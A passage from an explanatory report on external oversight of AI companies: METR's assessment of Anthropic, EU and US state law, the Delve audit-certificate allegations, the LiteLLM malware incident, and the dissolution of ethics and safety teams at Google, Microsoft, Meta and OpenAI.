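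In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. As its policy allows, Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, had concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

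The change came five days after METR published, but the timing doesn't establish whether METR caused it. Anthropic's "may imminently meet" wording dates from the same week as METR's assessment, and new internal results could have led to the same announcement. METR had also been working inside the company since August, so it may have influenced Anthropic before publishing anything.

### What the public can check

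METR could report its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

| Finding or statement | What a public reader can check |
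|---|---|
| Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | METR's statement and Anthropic's stated reason |
| Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast | The general method and the range of results, but not the tests of unreleased models |
| AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration | Only that METR made this judgement, since Anthropic redacted evidence behind it |
| The August report understated the acceleration | The public wording, but the private wording only where METR quotes it |
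| Anthropic has met its threshold | The policy and the company's announcement, but not the forecasts behind it |

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, but Anthropic supplied those scores, and METR neither requested nor received access to test the models itself.

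Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. This is public only because METR disclosed it. METR also published a table of the evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, which at least shows readers where they are relying on its judgement. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Legislators could then examine it without the company's permission, but they might lack METR's expertise.

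The assessment had the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues describe for AAL-2 on one question, but it was far from an audit of the whole company.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring an outside assessment. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models in addition to running their own tests.

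There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to help end that shortage. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, though the Act's own duties apply to every developer it covers. The code's outside evaluators test models, so their results would not necessarily reveal how a company makes its safety decisions.

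California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

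New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but neither state's law requires developers to commission an outside audit. METR's assessment therefore went well beyond what either state requires.

Anthropic says that the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A voluntary pledge like this leaves open who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator may see and who can edit the result. METR's experience shows how much those terms matter.

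### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license private organisations to check AI companies. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in 2019. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a low rate of dangerous failures, and license competing private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would choose its regulator. A regulator that was too lenient could lose its licence, a stronger penalty than any METR's readers can impose.

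California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have created such a system for AI and given some legal protection to developers certified by a licensed organisation. It stalled in the legislature that year. Connecticut has gone further, but only as far as a 2026 pilot programme of independent assessments, which is too new to show whether the verifiers will be strict.

Legal protection would give developers a good reason to take part, since a certificate that helps in court is more useful than one that only impresses customers. It would also make lenient verifiers more attractive. If a developer passed a weak check and its model then harmed someone, the victim could find it harder to win compensation, so the developer would risk less by choosing a lenient verifier. A licensing authority would have to detect such leniency by rechecking some of the verifiers' work, which would require the same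 scarce experts and confidential access that the verifiers need.

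## Case reports: disputed certificates and dissolved ethics bodies

Few authorities recheck verifiers' work, so lenient checks more often come to light through a leak, an accident or a lawsuit. Such cases can show in detail how a safeguard failed, but not how often safeguards fail. Three bad certificates out of ten would be much more worrying than three out of ten thousand. Published cases also aren't a fair sample, because journalists have little reason to write about a committee that quietly fixed a product, and nobody can write about a failure that stayed hidden.

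### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 security certificates and similar documents. Its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, left MIT in 2023 to build it, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). These documents cover data security rather than AI, but several of Delve's best-known customers are AI companies, and AI certificates also depend on the auditor being independent of whoever helps the client prepare.

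In December 2025 a few hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email about a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports, which the sender claimed were fraudulent. Kaushik confirmed the leak but assured clients that their reports were still valid, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

The following March, DeepDelver published a long investigation, *Delve* (2026). The anonymous author claimed to work for a Delve client and to have pooled evidence with people at other clients. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the central evidence was a comparison of the leaked reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors. In all 259 Type II reports, which cover how well a firm's controls worked over a period of time, the auditor's conclusions were identical, including a sentence with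 a missing word.

DeepDelver also described being a Delve customer. Delve asked for $15,000 and settled for $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. Its software offered ready-made board minutes, three security incidents and ten default risks, which the client could simply accept. A public page listing the client's security measures was complete before the client had done any work. Later, the page still listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that, DeepDelver wrote, had never taken place.

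Delve denied wrongdoing in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* and in later statements.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and alone issue the reports |
| Over 99% of recent clients went to two audit firms that approved whatever they received | Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from a network of established, accredited firms |
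| The reports are copies of one another | Compliance frameworks are standardised, and templates are normal in the industry |
| Delve supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of meetings that never happened | Delve supplied templates and does not fake evidence |
| The product contains almost no AI or real automation | Its AI automated 70% of a security questionnaire, and the product has more than 600 automated tests |

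The identical wording is less damaging than it looks, because accountants deliberately use standard language for their opinions so that readers notice when one departs from it. A repeated missing word suggests that the reports came from one template that nobody proofread, but auditors could still have tested the controls.

The identical conclusions are more suspicious. If one client in fifty would have given a diligent auditor reason to change the standard conclusion, the chance that none of 259 clients would do so is about 0.5%. If the figure was only one in 200, the chance is about 27%, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well prepared the clients were. An auditor can also list smaller failures elsewhere in a report and still reach the usual conclusion.

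The most serious allegation, which IANS attributes to DeepDelver, is that some conclusions existed before the observation period had ended. An auditor can't know in March how a control will work in May. Delve may have been preparing drafts for auditors to correct, but then one would expect some of the 259 to contain corrections.

### Who could have noticed

The clients could have noticed first, since a company knows whether its board met. DeepDelver admits adopting policies that the company knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. This differs slightly from the deliberate faking in the theoretical example, because the client didn't set out to deceive anyone. The form was already filled in, and correcting it would have taken a week.

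Other clients may have done the work properly. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), published the day after the allegations, said that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. If so, the report Scape had paid for could no longer distinguish it from a careless company.

The auditors were the main safeguard. Under American accounting standards, they must design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains how a company that sells compliance software can undermine their independence. It may supply a large share of an auditor's clients, set the deadline, or sell the audit as part of a package and fix the fee. An auditor who annoys the software company could lose hundreds of fees instead of one, so the pressure is potentially worse than in ordinary certification, where each client chooses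 its own auditor.

The ethics rules address some of this. Auditors must set the fee themselves, and promising a "100% pass rate" may break the advertising rules even if the software company makes the promise. DeepDelver says Delve told clients that it had never failed an audit. That record could result from good preparation or from auditors who pass everyone.

American accounting firms also undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of their work. A reviewer who looks at only one SOC 2 file may find nothing wrong with it, because copying shows only when reports are compared. In May 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, alerted reviewers to this problem (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy). When there are warning signs such as unreasonable timelines, reviewers should now often compare about five files from different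 partners. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients don't meet professional standards.

If a firm copies every report, comparing any two files will reveal it. If it copies only a fifth of them, a random sample of five will include two or more copies about 26% of the time. The new method should therefore catch a firm that copies every report, but it could easily miss one that copies only for its cheapest clients.

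The buyers who read these reports had less evidence, because each supplier normally sends only one. But a large retailer with several suppliers audited by the same firm could have compared their reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* carried a warning in February 2026, a month before the allegations. In it, Terry O'Brien of the auditing firm Schellman complained about template reports that differed only in the client's logo, though he did not name Delve.

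The same article advises companies to ask about an audit firm's size and capacity. If a firm has five examiners and signs 1,000 reports a year, each examiner has little more than one working day per report. Even a buyer who doesn't understand security can see that this is too little time.

### What anyone has established

Within weeks, the start-up investor Y Combinator dropped Delve. On 24 March Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. In April it announced that it was removing substandard audit firms from its network, and Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a TechCrunch article. He conceded that some auditors had been inadequate but did not admit that Delve had fabricated anything.

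By June 2026 the AICPA had announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. It did not name the vendor, though the description fits Delve. The AICPA can discipline member auditors who have broken professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state accountancy boards. It has no comparable authority over ISO 27001 certificates, which fall under a separate accreditation system.

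No court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on the allegations. The AICPA has since proposed changes to the criteria that auditors use for SOC 2 reports, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The proposal isn't a judgement on Delve. Better criteria might make future reports more useful, but auditors who don't apply the present criteria might not apply new ones either.

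According to Corporate Compliance Insights, at least one public company relied on a Delve report to advertise its SOC 2 Type II status in filings to the US financial regulator. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten controls at random and check that current evidence for each exists. Five random checks would find no missing controls about 3% of the time if half the controls on a list were missing, and about 59% of the time if a tenth were missing.

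### Malware at a certified company

LiteLLM, a Delve customer, makes free software that connects developers to more than 100 AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, less than a week after DeepDelver's post, attackers published two malicious versions of it in the public library where Python programmers download software. TechInformed reports that the malware was designed to collect passwords and access keys and send them to the attackers.

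The compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes. A week later, LiteLLM had almost 3.5 million downloads a day. That rate would mean about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many of these might be of older, clean versions. A researcher at another company discovered the attack because a bug in the malware crashed his computer.

LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Apostol notes in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that the company had obtained both through Delve. The attackers got in through Trivy, a program LiteLLM used to scan its software for security flaws, so a worthless certificate does not by itself explain the breach. On 19 March they used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system ran one.

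A diligent auditor visiting LiteLLM in January would have seen that the company scanned its software with Trivy and recorded, correctly, that the control worked, because nobody had yet tampered with Trivy. The attackers needed five days, so they could have finished long before the next audit, which might have been a year away.

An auditor who examined LiteLLM's build system closely might still have reduced the damage. She could have objected that LiteLLM kept permanent publishing passwords where the system could read them, and that it let the system fetch Trivy without specifying an exact version. Specifying a version might not have been enough, however, because the attackers also hijacked some of the labels that identify Trivy's versions. A company that relied on one of those labels could still have received the malicious program.

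So the incident is poor evidence about Delve. A company could have suffered or escaped the same attack depending on which scanner it used, whether its audit was honest and careful or its report was faked. Jeff Brown of IANS points out that a SOC 2 Type II report was never meant to guarantee security. It covers selected controls during a limited period.

LiteLLM announced that it would seek both certifications again, using Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and independent auditors. It also paused new releases and changed its release process. Those changes probably matter more to its users than recertification.

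### Certificates that don't address the dispute

A sound certificate can also be irrelevant to a dispute. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, while authors were suing it for downloading pirated books. That June a federal judge ruled that training AI models on the authors' books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

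This doesn't suggest that the auditors made a mistake. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, before the standard existed. The standard includes controls on data, so the certificate might offer some reassurance about how the company would handle a new dataset. But an author could not use it to find out whether her book was already in the library, or what Anthropic owed her.

The closest real counterpart to the hiring vendor's problem is a lawsuit against Workday, a large American maker of personnel software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*,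 2026).

Workday says that its software does not discriminate and that its customers make the hiring decisions. But in 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

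Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this "odd", since Workday is based in California and the argument seemed to expose it to the laws of every other state and country instead. These decisions concern whether Mobley may pursue his claims. The court has not found that the software discriminates.

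Data on how the software scored thousands of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and on what employers did with the scores, would help decide that. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would provide neither. The paperwork behind a certificate could still become important in court, for example if a vendor predicted in its impact assessment that its tool might reject older applicants and then did nothing about it.

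### Google's nine-day council

Internal bodies can fail more abruptly than certificates because the company that creates one can usually close it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that firms can scale back internal governance with outsiders seeing little of it, and cite closures and reorganisations at Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's outside council, by contrast, collapsed publicly.

Google senior executive Kent Walker announced the company's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It had eight members, including a philosopher, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company, and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member declined his seat within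 days.

Google cancelled the council on 4 April, saying it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. No body of the same form replaced it. Google argued that its internal system remained in place, with a team for everyday questions, a group of senior experts and a council of executives for the hardest cases.

The outside council never met, so no one can know whether its advice would have improved any product. It could only advise, and Google had not committed to following or publishing the advice. The episode shows that a company can abolish such a body overnight, and that Google's employees had more influence than the council did, although they used it to stop a governance body rather than a product.

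### The closed teams at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. It had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven, and Microsoft closed the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording in which an executive told the team in 2022 that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

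Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which continued after the closure. That May it counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Former members of the closed team told Platformer that the office wrote policies and their team had turned them into design decisions.

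Both accounts could be true, because a company can employ more people on responsible AI and still lose the ones who knew how to fix a particular kind of problem. The team had warned, for example, that an image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles. Headcount alone doesn't show whether that work moved. One would also need to know who took it over and whether they could still get engineers to change the product.

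Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to the group that runs its AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said that Meta would continue to invest in responsible AI and that putting staff closer to product development would help it meet future needs.

There is a reasonable argument for moving ethics staff into product teams. Someone who sits with the engineers can object in the first week, whereas the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' interviews often heard about a model too late. But she may then report to the manager whose launch she would delay. In terms of the three lines model, Meta moved people from the specialists who challenge product teams into the teams themselves. They probably gained information and lost independence, and which mattered more depends on whether product managers wanted to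 solve the problems.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

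OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Another co-founder, John Schulman, took charge of alignment research but left for Anthropic three months later. Later in May, the board created a safety committee, the forerunner of the foundation committee that can now halt a release.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had decided to leave to publish more freely and be more independent. OpenAI moved the other members to existing teams. Brundage later promoted the independent audits of frontier developers discussed above.

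OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission, followed a similar course. In early 2026 the company reassigned the team's six or seven members and made its leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation, which may well be accurate for such a small team. Outsiders find it hard to establish even basic facts about these changes. In summer 2026, for example, there was a dispute over whether the preparedness team still existed.

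OpenAI has repeatedly broken up teams whose members could build knowledge and relationships over several years, but it has also gained a committee with formal power to stop a launch. The committee needs information from staff who know the models well, and frequent reorganisations can make those staff harder to find. But the old teams could do little if managers ignored them, and Leike complained largely that managers had other priorities.

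### Google's weapons pledge

A company can also keep its governance bodies and change the rule they apply. In June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

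Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the new principles in a joint post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development and work with companies that share their values. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight, due diligence, and projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also kept a commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

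Google argues that careful judgement can replace a fixed ban. Some military uses, such as defending a hospital's computers, could plausibly do more good than harm, and the old list already allowed many of those. But the new rule is much harder to check. A single contract to build AI for a weapon would clearly have breached the old one. To show a breach now, a reviewer would have to prove that Google had misjudged the benefits and risks, probably without seeing the contract.

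Google Cloud holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. When Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, an auditor had no obvious reason to withdraw the certificate, because the standard lets managers decide whether the company's AI policy rules out weapons.
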